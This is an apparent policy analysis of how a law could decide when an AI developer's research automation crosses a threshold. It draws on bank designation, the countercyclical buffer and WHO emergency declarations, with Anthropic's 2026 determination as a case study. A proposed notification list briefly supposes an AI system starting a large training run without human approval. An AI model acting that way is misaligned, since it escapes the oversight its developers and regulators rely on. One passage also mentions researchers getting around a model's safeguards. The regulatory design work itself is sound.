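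Some revisions are necessary because tests become outdated and definitions turn out to be wrong. A fixed timetable for revisions makes it harder to change a threshold just as a company approaches it. The Federal Reserve is considering adjusting thresholds set in dollars every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Five years is too long for AI, so a regulator might review the definitions annually. It could calculate results under both the old and new definitions for a year and keep the old threshold in force until that year ends.

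### Which remedies work, and what they cost honest developers

Companies can still game a trigger that uses several metrics. Most US bank thresholds use asset size, sometimes combined with other measures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line*. The international capital score used 12 indicators, yet Garcia and colleagues found that the largest banks lowered their figures in almost all the categories at year-end. National lists of important banks were harder to game. Banks on those lists had such large shares of their home markets that they could do little to lower their requirements, and they showed no unusual year-end dip. A regulator should therefore choose at least some quantities that are hard to change for a short time, such as the computing power that internal agents use.

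If the obligations apply only when a developer crosses every threshold, it can avoid them by keeping one metric below its threshold. If crossing any one threshold is enough, honest developers face more false alarms. With three independent metrics that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. Requiring two of the three reduces the chance of a false trigger to under 1%, and a developer that wants to cheat must then keep two metrics below their thresholds.

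Averages work well against brief changes. If AI's share is 44% for twelve weeks and the company cuts it to 34% for the last week of the quarter, a reading on the final day gives 34% but the average is 43%. Garcia and colleagues cite earlier US evidence that greater use of quarterly averages removed much of the window dressing of capital ratios. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) proposes replacing some year-end figures with annual averages. The Basel Committee (2026), which sets international banking standards, published final measures against window dressing in October, after calling the practice "unacceptable" in a 2024 consultation. Averaging does not stop a firm from staying small all year, as the French evidence shows.

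Using averages means extra reporting for honest firms. The Canadian Bankers Association, or CBA (2024), objected to how many new figures banks had to supply, particularly daily averages, and favoured the quarter-end averages they already publish. AI developers should find daily averages of computing use easy to produce because computing logs are automatic. Rating who led each task every day would take a lot of work, but a random sample would be enough.

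Smaller steps reduce the reward for avoidance. The Cleveland Fed study found stronger clustering at $100 billion, where new kinds of requirement begin, than at $250 billion, where existing ones mostly get stricter. If a developer owed one percent of its computing power for every percentage point of AI's share above 20, it would still owe a fifth at 40%. But with an $8 billion computing budget, staying at 39.9% would save it only $8 million a year, instead of the $1.6 billion it would save if the full obligation began at 40%. The drawback is that honest developers would owe something at a lower level of automation, and small measurement errors would always slightly change the amount.

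Group-wide consolidation is the most direct way to stop developers from avoiding the trigger by moving work elsewhere, but it burdens suppliers. A contractor with five employees might have to record which parts of its work AI did. The law could exempt small contracts that together make up no more than 5% of a developer's research spending. The combined limit would prevent the developer from splitting a large project among a hundred exempt firms.

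An anti-avoidance clause would let the regulator disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to stay below the threshold. US tax law has a similar test, which generally requires a transaction to change the taxpayer's economic position meaningfully and to have a substantial purpose besides saving tax. Such a clause can catch moves that nobody foresaw, but it also creates uncertainty for a developer that wants to open a foreign office or buy a start-up for ordinary reasons. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by giving binding advance rulings within, say, 30 days.

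Unannounced sampling makes it hard for a company to distort the figures by changing its behavior for a few days. If it does so on only 5 of a quarter's 65 working days, the chance that five randomly chosen days are all among those 5 is less than one in eight million. Sampling is weaker against short bursts of automation. Five random days have only a 22% chance of including any day of a three-day project that agents ran alone, so the checker should also have continuous computing logs. If each visit takes ten employees two hours, five visits take 100 staff hours a quarter and also interrupt work.

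Regulators should be sceptical when developers say such measures are unaffordable. *Watch What They Do* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) used the clustering of banks below regulatory thresholds to estimate what the Dodd-Frank rules cost them. The costs were substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to a single developer. If a company won't spend $50 million on restructuring to escape a duty it says will cost $1 billion, it may not believe its own figure.

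## Borrowing designation procedures from banking and public health

Even if developers report their figures honestly, someone has to decide whether a developer has crossed the threshold. Bank supervisors and the World Health Organization (WHO) have made similar decisions for years. They use incomplete evidence to place a bank, a company or an outbreak in a class that carries special duties or powers, a step known as designation. Some of their procedures follow a published formula, and others rely almost entirely on judgement.

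### Scoring the world's largest banks

A global systemically important bank is one whose failure could damage the world economy. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, identified the first group in November 2011 (*2025 list of global systemically important banks*, 2025). These banks must hold extra capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses.

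The Basel Committee scores banks on 13 indicators in five categories. An earlier version, which banks learned to lower at year-end, had 12.

| Category (20% each) | Indicators, with their weight in the total |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims (10%) and liabilities (10%) |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system, liabilities within it, and securities outstanding (6.67% each) |
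| Substitutability | Assets in custody and payments (6.67% each), underwriting and trading volume (3.33% each) |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, and securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |

For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of banks that includes the world's 75 largest, then multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the total scores 300 basis points. The overall score is the average of the five category scores.

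The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* gives totals for its sample of banks at the end of 2024, which can be used to score an invented bank. The bank has exposures of €2,246 billion, or 2% of the €112,282 billion total, so it scores 200 for size. Its cross-border claims are €796 billion out of €26,525 billion (300 points) and its cross-border liabilities are €436 billion out of €21,778 billion (200 points), so it scores the average, 250, for cross-border activity. If it also scores 120 for interconnectedness, 620 for substitutability and 60 for complexity, its substitutability score is reduced to 500. The committee caps that category because it found in 2013 that the category affected some banks more than intended. The bank's final score is the average of the five category scores, (200 + 250 + 120 + 500 + 60) ÷ 5, or 226.

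A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, and its surcharge rises with its score in steps called buckets. The surcharge is 1% of risk-weighted assets for scores from 130 to 229, 1.5% from 230, 2% from 330, 2.5% from 430 and 3.5% from 530. The invented bank's surcharge is 1%. Without the cap, the bank would score 250 and its surcharge would be 1.5%. The surcharge would also rise to 1.5% if the bank's exposures grew by about €225 billion.

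No bank is in the 3.5% bucket, which is the highest. The Basel Committee left it empty by design to discourage the largest banks from growing further. If a bank moves into it, the committee will add a higher bucket.

Supervisors can override the score, but only in exceptional cases and with documented evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the requirement than to raise it, while foreign supervisors need a stronger case to raise it. The committee also tells supervisors to consider how much damage a bank's failure would do and to ignore how likely the failure is. Supervisors therefore don't have to argue that a healthy bank is likely to fail, which they could rarely prove.

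The procedure is regular but slow. The November 2026 list of global systemic banks has 29 banks and only two changes (Gandel, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, 2026). BNP Paribas's capital buffer requirement rose from 1.5% to 2%, and that of the Japanese bank MUFG fell from 1.5% to 1%. BNP Paribas's new requirement is based on data from 31 December 2025 and takes effect two years later, on 1 January 2028 (Boursorama, *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR*, 2026). Reductions normally apply at once, although national authorities may delay them (Portfolio, *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát*, 2026).

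US law makes designation automatic. Under the federal rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, a bank holding company is systemically important if its score is at least 130, and the company must calculate the score itself every year. A research-automation law could work the same way, but use the outside checker's figure instead of the company's own.

Legislators should not define the trigger as a share of a total, as the bank score does. If every bank doubled in size, each bank's share would stay the same, and so would its score. A score built this way for AI developers would stay flat while the whole industry automated its research, which is when a trigger matters most. Such a score could help decide which developers are important enough for a law to cover, but the trigger itself needs a fixed scale.

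### Designating companies one at a time

The Dodd-Frank Act gave the United States a more discretionary procedure for financial companies that are not banks, such as insurers. It set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council may place a company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's "material financial distress", or the nature and scale of its activities, "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". The Act gives no formula for deciding this. The decision requires the votes of two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair's, according to the council's notice in the Federal Register (2026).

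The council has designated four companies, which the law firm Paul, Weiss lists as AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife. None of them is still designated. The council released GE Capital in 2016, after the company cut its assets by more than half, and released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018.

MetLife went to court instead. The council had moved the insurer to the last stage of its review in July 2013 and designated it about 17 months later, in December 2014. In March 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found the designation arbitrary and capricious, the usual ground on which US courts overturn an agency's reasoning. Her opinion in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) says that two of the council's own definitions were "ignored or, at least, abandoned".

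The council's 2012 guidance included a company's vulnerability to distress in the analysis. In MetLife's case, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2016), the council assumed that the company would fail. The guidance also defined a threat to stability by the severity of the damage to the economy, but the council never tried to quantify MetLife's effect. An agency may change its approach, but it must acknowledge the change and explain it.

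The judge's other objection was that the council had not considered what designation would cost MetLife. The council argued that this cost had nothing to do with whether MetLife's distress would threaten the economy. Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* summarises the ruling as saying that the council could not know whether designation was reasonable without knowing whether it did more harm than good. Dechert welcomed the ruling, and had acted for a group supporting MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, and no higher court ruled on the argument.

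The council has since rewritten its guidance repeatedly, while the statute has stayed the same. In 2019 it promised to deal with risky activities across the market before singling out any company, to weigh costs against benefits, and to assess how likely a company was to get into distress. In 2023 it withdrew all three promises. In March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose restoring most of the 2019 approach, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The proposal would also require a threat of "severe damage" to the economy, a higher standard than the one adopted in 2023. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the July meeting shows that the council was still working on the final text, so the 2023 guidance remained in force.

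In Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), three advocacy groups object that the proposal would make it harder to designate dangerous firms. But the council hardly used this power even under the looser guidance. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of federal inspectors general, found that the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council said this was because it had not selected any company for designation.

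It may be that no company deserved designation in those years. Other committees kept monitoring risks, and the inspectors found no breach of the council's legal duties. But a regulator can easily stop using a power it isn't required to use, especially after losing in court. A research-automation law could require the regulator to publish a decision on every covered developer each quarter, even when the decision is to do nothing.

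The MetLife case also suggests that such a law should state whether the regulator has to show that harm is likely, or only that AI's share of the research or the pace of progress has reached the threshold. The law should also state whether the legislature has already weighed the costs of the duties. If the law leaves these questions open, a developer can raise both in court. If the agency answers them in guidance, a court may hold the agency to that guidance when it wants to depart from it, or the agency's next leaders may replace the guidance.

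Dodd-Frank's emergency procedure is worth copying with little change. It lets the council designate a company without the usual notice and hearing, if the council tells the company within 24 hours and lets it ask for a hearing afterwards. A developer whose AI systems are already designing their successors should not have 17 months to contest a designation before it takes effect.

### A buffer that follows the credit cycle

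The countercyclical capital buffer applies to every bank that lends in a country. National authorities raise it when credit is growing dangerously fast and lower it in a crisis so that banks can keep lending. In its 2010 guidance, the Basel Committee provides a formula but tells authorities not to follow it mechanically.

The formula starts with total private credit as a percentage of GDP. A statistical method called a Hodrick-Prescott filter draws a smooth trend through past values, using only data that were available at the time. A smoothing parameter of 400,000 makes the trend move very slowly. The gap is the current ratio minus the trend, and it determines the buffer:

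- If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the buffer is 0.
- If the gap is between 2 and 10 points, the buffer is 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8.
- If the gap is above 10 points, the buffer is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets.

If credit is 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25%. The committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 points by looking at past banking crises. It wanted the gap to pass 2 points at least two or three years before a crisis, because banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase and then need time to build up capital. A reduction takes effect immediately.

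Authorities have often set buffers above or below what the formula gives. Britain, Denmark, Ireland and Lithuania all raised their buffers before the pandemic while the formula gave zero. Credit had boomed before 2008 and then shrunk, so the slow trend stayed above the actual ratio for years and hid any new build-up. China set no buffer in early 2016, although its gap was about 30 points, three times the level at which the formula reaches its maximum.

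In 2020 the formula would have pointed towards higher buffers just as banks needed relief, because GDP collapsed and pushed up the ratio of credit to GDP. The Bank of England instead cut its buffer from 1% to zero that March, and many other authorities made similar cuts. Several countries have since adopted a positive buffer for normal times, so they no longer wait for the gap to widen before requiring one. Britain's is 2%.

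The published figure is useful even when authorities ignore it, because outsiders can see the departure and ask for reasons, so a legislator need not take this record as proof that formulas don't work. The formula's sliding scale would also suit a trigger based on speed. Suppose a developer had to devote none of its computing power to safety research while its progress ran at up to 1.2 times the baseline rate, 20% at 2 times or more, and a proportionate amount in between. Under METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic, the company would have to devote 17.5%. The dispute over whether the figure was 1.97 or 2 would change the requirement by less than 1% of the company's computing power.

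The notice periods would need to be reversed for AI research, however. Banks get a year to comply with an increase in required capital because capital is slow to raise, while a decrease takes effect immediately because a credit crunch is urgent. In AI research, the urgent moment comes when progress speeds up, so the duties should start quickly and end slowly. Companies could also comply sooner than banks, because reassigning chips they already own is much faster than raising capital.

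### Declaring a health emergency

WHO's procedure separates the duty to report an event from the decision that it is an emergency. Under the International Health Regulations, a government that learns of an unusual outbreak has to answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

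If the answer to at least two of the four questions in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, require notification whatever the answers. WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to verify them.

The director-general then decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern, meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. A committee of outside experts advises the director-general, who can reject its advice. In July 2022 most members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox, but the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. The affected government can present its views to the committee but has no formal appeal.

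WHO took far too long to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa. The outbreak in Guinea became public on 23 March 2014, and WHO made the declaration on 8 August, 138 days later. By then, countries had reported more than 1,700 cases. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that senior staff had worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. In a later Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, WHO's emergency committee advised against a declaration three times before supporting one in July 2019.

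With COVID-19 the delay was shorter, but the disease was spreading faster. WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but could not agree, and WHO declared the emergency on 30 January. In that last week, confirmed cases rose from 581 to 7,818, partly because testing increased. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf later concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January.

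The panel also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration. WHO's emergency recommendations are not binding, so an earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had chosen to act on it. This is a strong reason to attach duties to a research-automation trigger in advance.

Reviewers have repeatedly blamed some of the delay on having only one level of alert. Officials hesitate to declare an emergency when the only alternative is no alert at all. The panel that reviewed the Ebola response in 2015 proposed an intermediate level, and another review made a similar proposal the following year. Countries negotiating new regulations discussed an "early action alert" below the emergency level but left it out.

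Since September 2025, amendments to the International Health Regulations have allowed WHO to declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing "public health emergency of international concern". The emergency must be caused by a communicable disease and meet four further conditions. The disease must be spreading widely across several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, causing substantial social or economic disruption, and requiring rapid international action across whole governments. A high risk is enough for any of the first three. The new level doesn't apply to countries that rejected the amendments, including the United States, and it doesn't speed up declarations at the lower level.

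The four-question test is the easiest part to adapt. A developer might have to notify the regulator within three days if two of the following were true:

1. AI's share of its research has risen by more than 10 percentage points in a quarter.
2. Its models have improved at more than 1.5 times the baseline rate over the past year.
3. An AI system has started a large training run without human approval.
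4. A research team has failed a comprehension audit.

Based on the published figures, Anthropic would have met the first two conditions by October 2026. Notification would take little work and a wrong answer would do little harm, so the questions could be less precise than the threshold for heavy duties.

### Rules and discretion compared

| | Systemically important banks | US non-bank companies | Countercyclical buffer | Health emergency |
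|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule or discretion | Formula, with rare overrides | Discretion under a broad statutory test | Discretion guided by a formula | Questions for notification, discretion for the declaration |
| Source of data | Standard reports from banks | Company records, regulators and public data | National credit and GDP statistics | Governments, unofficial reports and experts |
| Speed | Two years from data to higher requirement | About 17 months for MetLife, with a faster emergency route | Up to 12 months' notice of an increase | 138 days for Ebola, 30 for COVID-19 |
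| Appeal | Through national law | Hearing, then a federal court | Through national law | None, but the affected country can give its views |
| Exit | New score every year, with reductions normally immediate | Annual review or a court order | Immediate cut when the authority chooses | Director-general ends it after expert advice |

The formula for large banks has the advantage of producing a decision every year, whether or not anyone wants one. Officials with more discretion have often waited, sometimes for political reasons. But authorities that followed the credit formula in 2020 would have made a recession worse. A sensible compromise is to let the trigger take effect automatically and give the regulator a short period to cancel it, with published reasons. The regulator would then have to justify doing nothing. As with the banks, the law could require stronger evidence for relaxing a duty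 than for tightening it.

A statute should normally keep a developer's duties in force during an appeal, because suspending them until the court rules would give every developer a reason to sue. MetLife stayed under federal supervision while it sued, and it still won a full remedy. Developers who must comply while they appeal deserve a quick hearing, because a mistaken order to give up a fifth of their computing power would be expensive and hard to compensate.

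### Where the analogy fails

There are far fewer frontier developers than large banks. In a sample of 75 banks, one bank's error or merger changes the others' scores only slightly, but one developer's could change them a lot in a sample of five. Published totals would also reveal secrets, since in a market with two large developers each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn its rival's. Any threshold that only one company is close to will look as if someone wrote it for that company, which makes accusations of favouritism harder to answer.

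Bank supervisors also had decades of data from many countries, including many crises, when they set the credit formula. Capability indices cover only a few years, and no past catastrophe shows what level of research automation is too high. The filter that estimates the credit trend would be especially misleading for AI. With only three years of quarterly data, it draws almost a straight line through all the points, including those from recent fast growth, so the trend absorbs part of any acceleration. That is another reason to fix the baseline in advance.

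The biggest difference is speed. If AI capabilities double every four months, as task horizons have recently, they would increase 64-fold in the two years between a bank's data and its surcharge, and eightfold during the buffer's 12-month notice period. Of the four procedures, only the health emergency was designed for something that grows this quickly, and its longest delays occurred because officials who already had alarming evidence disagreed about what to call it.

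Banking rules are also designed for companies that might fail, whereas a research-automation trigger applies to a company whose research is going unusually well. Such a company is likely to be popular with investors and able to pay for a long lawsuit. It may also be the government's main supplier of AI, and then the officials responsible for designating it will have their own reasons to delay.

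## Setting the threshold early enough to allow for delay

Deciding that a developer has crossed a threshold takes time, and AI's share of the research keeps rising in the meantime. If the duties have to be in force when AI leads half the work, the threshold must be well below half. How far below depends on the length of the delay and how fast AI's share is rising.

### Where the time goes

The delay has seven stages. AI starts to do more of the work, and data on the change accumulate. The developer turns the data into an estimate, an outsider checks it, and an official makes a finding. The developer may then challenge the finding, and finally the duty takes effect. No research-automation trigger has gone through all seven stages, but Anthropic's reports and the procedures in other fields give times for most of them.

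How soon a change appears in the data depends on what is being measured. Computing logs record agents' work immediately, but a capability index can't change until a new model has been trained and tested. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so even a developer working at that pace gets a new data point only every month or two.

Reporting schedules add to the delay. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August, so a change just after one report's cut-off date could go unreported for six months. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why they updated the International AI Safety Report within a year of its first edition in January 2025. By August, the task horizon of the best systems had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

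Making an estimate is fairly quick. Anthropic published its automation figures for August on 17 September, 17 days after the month ended. Its August risk report covered models as of 15 July and was public by 14 August, when Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described it.

Outside checks have taken much longer. METR published its review of the February report on 8 May, between ten and fourteen weeks later. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and used only the report, but their review appeared 67 days after Benzinga's article. METR's review of the research chapter took 83 days. These are calendar times and include Anthropic's review before publication, so the analysis may have taken much less time.

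The later stages vary most. Anthropic has drafted a US bill under which evaluators would have to report a serious danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic đề xuất cơ chế đình chỉ các mô hình AI* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. But the 72 hours start only when the evaluation ends, so the deadline would not shorten the earlier stage that has been slow in practice.

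Governments can act quickly when they want to. In mid-June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable model, after researchers at Amazon got around its safeguards. The ban also covered foreign-born people working in the United States, including some of Anthropic's researchers, and the company cut off every user. Investor.bg's *Anthropic се споразумя с администрацията на Тръмп за възстановяване на достъпа*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the two sides settled and access returned after two and a half weeks. But Anthropic ended that dispute by fixing a specific flaw, and a disagreement about how fast its research is going can't be settled that way.

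| Stage | Short case | Long case |
|---|---|---|
| The change appears in the data | At once, in computing logs | Six months, with half-yearly reports |
| The developer makes an estimate | 17 days, for the automation figures | 30 days, for the August risk report |
| An outsider checks it | 67 days, for one chapter of the August report | Up to 14 weeks, for the February report |
| Someone makes a finding | 5 days, from METR's report to Anthropic's own determination | 17 months, for MetLife |
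| The developer challenges it | Two and a half weeks, for Fable | 15 months, for MetLife's court case |
| The duty takes effect | At once, if the law allows no notice period | 12 months, for the countercyclical buffer |

The short cases add up to about three and a half months and the long ones to about four and a half years. Nobody has observed either total, because the times come from different fields. A legal challenge adds no delay if the duties stay in force while a court hears it.

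The delay under a quarterly trigger would probably be near the short end of the range. Suppose the outside check and official decision take ten weeks from the end of the quarter, and the developer then has three weeks to comply. If a change occurred on the first day of the quarter, the developer would not have to comply until 26 weeks later (13 + 10 + 3), or six months.

### Anthropic's sequence in 2026

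Anthropic is the only frontier developer observed to have changed its determination on a threshold of this kind from "not yet" to "met". Zinner compared the three versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares.

| Date | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
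| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5, with no finding of a sustained doubling |
| 26 October | Original prospectus | Anthropic may not identify an acceleration "until after it has occurred" |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment and review | Progress has roughly doubled, and the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold |
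| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. It also believed its models had been "a key factor" in keeping the faster trend going. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold.

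The published estimates then rose quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz lists at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card, about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card and 1.9 in METR's report, which came out about six weeks after the Opus card. Anthropic's actual pace need not have changed much in that time. METR had added newer models, so at least part of the rise reflected changes that had already happened.

Anthropic warned investors in its original prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the first amendment, it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards.

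If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, its determination came at least 118 days late. Nobody contested the finding, and meeting the threshold triggered no duty expensive enough to be worth fighting. A legal process with more at stake could easily take longer. But Anthropic and METR were working out how to measure acceleration as they went, so a second attempt should be quicker.

Meeting the threshold also left the next steps undecided. In the second amendment, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and assessing the underlying data.

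### Why the last two documents are consistent

The system card of 9 November covers one model and the filing of 10 November covers the company's overall progress, so both can be true.

A single model meets the threshold if it can replace the whole research staff, and Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to doing so. A doubling of the pace of progress is a property of a series of models rather than of any one model.

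The policy covers any doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", and the company based its determination on what it expected "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Suppose a company's index normally rises 10 points a year. Over the past year it rose 19 points, 9.5 in each half, so no model released so far shows a doubling. The company expects its next model to add 12 points over the next six months. The index would then have risen 21.5 points in a year (9.5 + 12), more than double the normal rate. The company could truthfully report that its current model does not meet the threshold and that it expects its pace to have doubled six months from now.

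The two statements are compatible, but outsiders can't check the more important one, which concerns future models. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models, among other evidence, from METR's assessment. The determination came before the company's own analysis, which McCandlish had promised on 5 November.

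### How low a threshold on AI's share would have to be

Suppose a duty must be in force when AI leads 50% of a developer's research, and the whole procedure takes six months. The necessary threshold can be calculated from Anthropic's share of AI-led work, which was below 1% in February 2026 (taken here as 1%) and 26% in August.

A logistic curve is a natural choice for a share, because it starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near 100%. On such a curve, the odds (the share of work that AI leads divided by the share it doesn't) grow by the same factor every month.

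The odds were 1 to 99 in February and 26 to 74 in August, about 35 times higher. At the same rate of growth, the odds six months before a 50% share (odds of 1 to 1) would be 1 to 35, a share of 2.8%. The threshold would therefore have to be near 3%.

For other delays, the threshold is 1 / (1 + g^d × (1 − b) / b), where b is the share at which the duty must bind, d is the delay in months and g is the factor by which the odds grow each month. Anthropic's two figures imply that g is about 1.81.

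This is an illustration, not a forecast. Two points can't show whether the curve is logistic, and no published figure confirms that the share reached 50% by early October 2026, as this curve implies. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. If that means Claude does half the work in June 2027, the odds grow only 1.11-fold a month after August, and the thresholds are much higher.

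| Delay | Threshold if growth continues as from February to August | Threshold if AI leads half the work in June 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| 2 months | 23.5% | 44.8% |
| 3 months | 14.5% | 42.2% |
| 6 months | 2.8% | 34.8% |
| 12 months | 0.1% | 22.2% |

The fast case is also sensitive to the February figure. If the true share was 0.5%, the threshold for a six-month delay falls from 2.8% to 1.4%.

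A threshold of 3% would be hard to use. On the fast curve, Anthropic passed 3% in April 2026, five months before it published its automation index. Rating errors also matter far more when the share is small. Suppose AI leads 1% of the work, and human or model raters wrongly rate 2% of the other tasks as "leads". The measured share would then be about 3%, and the trigger would fire when the true share was only a third of the threshold.

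Shortening the delay makes more sense. In the fast case, cutting it from six months to two raises the necessary threshold from 2.8% to 23.5%, which a sample of tasks can measure much more reliably. A legislator who can't shorten the delay could use a different quantity for the early signal, such as the share of work at "collaborates" or above, which had already passed 90% at Anthropic when "leads" was at 26%.

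### How long it takes to detect a doubling

A trigger based on the speed of progress has an additional delay, because a faster trend has to continue for some time before anyone can distinguish it from noise. If models appear at a steady pace, the error of a fitted slope shrinks roughly with the 3/2 power of the time observed. Doubling the period doubles the distance between the first and last points, which halves the error, and doubles the number of points, which reduces the error by a further factor of about 1.4 (the square root of 2).

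METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, from a year of data, extends by a factor of about 1.37 on either side of its geometric midpoint. With half a year of data, the error on a logarithmic scale would be 2.8 times as large. A true doubling could then produce an interval from about 0.8 to 4.8, which includes 1, meaning no acceleration.

The table extends the calculation to other periods, for a trigger that fires when the central estimate reaches 1.5. A false alarm is when the trigger fires although the pace hasn't changed, and a miss is when it doesn't fire although the pace has doubled.

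| Time since the change | Typical interval if the pace has doubled | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.8 to 4.8 | 18% | 26% |
| 9 months | 1.2 to 3.2 | 5% | 12% |
| 12 months | 1.5 to 2.7 | Under 1% | 4% |

These figures are rough. They attribute all of METR's uncertainty to the later slope, although some comes from the baseline. This probably makes short periods look slightly worse than they are. The figures also leave out the effect of the analyst's choice of method.

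The threshold should be lower than the acceleration that worries the legislator. If the trigger fires only at a central estimate of 2, it will miss a true doubling half the time, however much data the regulator collects, because the estimate is as likely to fall below 2 as above it. A threshold of 1.5 leaves room for error.

If a law requires nine months of data and its duties take three more months to apply, they will begin a year after the change. If progress has doubled in speed, the developer will by then have made two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. A slope ratio is therefore a poor early signal, but a good way to confirm signs of a change in records that respond faster.

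### Weighing false alarms against misses

The right balance between false alarms and misses depends on how much harm each does. Under a rule that takes a fifth of an $8 billion annual computing budget, a false alarm deprives the developer of $400 million of computing a quarter. The harm from a miss is much harder to estimate, since it depends on how dangerous fast, poorly supervised research turns out to be.

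A legislator can still make the choice explicit by stating how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm. If a miss would be R times as bad, acting is worthwhile once the chance that the developer has crossed the threshold exceeds 1 / (1 + R). That is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 10% if a miss is nine times as bad. Given the rough 40% chance that Anthropic's progress had more than doubled by October, acting would have been worthwhile if a miss was more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

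Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional makes the best case for taking false alarms seriously. Besides the harm to medicine and safety research, he fears that policies against using AI to improve AI would damage economic growth and national security. A trigger that repeatedly gave false alarms would also lose the support it needs when the danger is real.

Testing every quarter makes a false alarm more likely than testing once. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years is about 46%. Overlapping data would lower that chance, but it would still be far above 5%.

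In 2026, however, most of the known errors were underestimates. The acceleration surprised METR's team, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's published estimates kept rising. This evidence covers one company in one year, and METR's own figure may be too high, but it is some reason to think that people watching a feedback loop tend to recognise it late.

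### One threshold or two tiers

With a single threshold, a legislator has to choose between triggering legal duties on weak evidence and triggering them late. Two thresholds can avoid much of this problem. The lower one serves as an early warning that starts an inspection and requires the developer to prepare, and the higher one imposes the heavy duties.

The main benefit is that the slow stages happen before the developer reaches the binding threshold. Once the early warning fires, the outside checker can get access to the records, settle disputes about definitions and agree on a baseline. The developer can work out which computing power it would reassign. If these steps take four months of a six-month delay, only two months remain when the developer reaches the higher threshold. In the fast case above, the early warning would still fire near 3%, but the heavy duties could wait until 23.5%.

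False alarms at the lower tier are cheap. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. At an assumed $10,000 per person-week, that comes to about $275,000, not counting the time of Anthropic's staff. Wrongly imposing the heavy duties for one quarter would cost $400 million, enough to pay for more than a thousand such inspections.

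Anthropic's policy has no lower tier, which left others very little time to prepare. METR describes the policy's research threshold as an early warning, but it is also a deadline. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that the company planned to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development, by the time it met the threshold. Investors first read that Anthropic might "imminently" meet the threshold eight days before it did, though the company may have known sooner.

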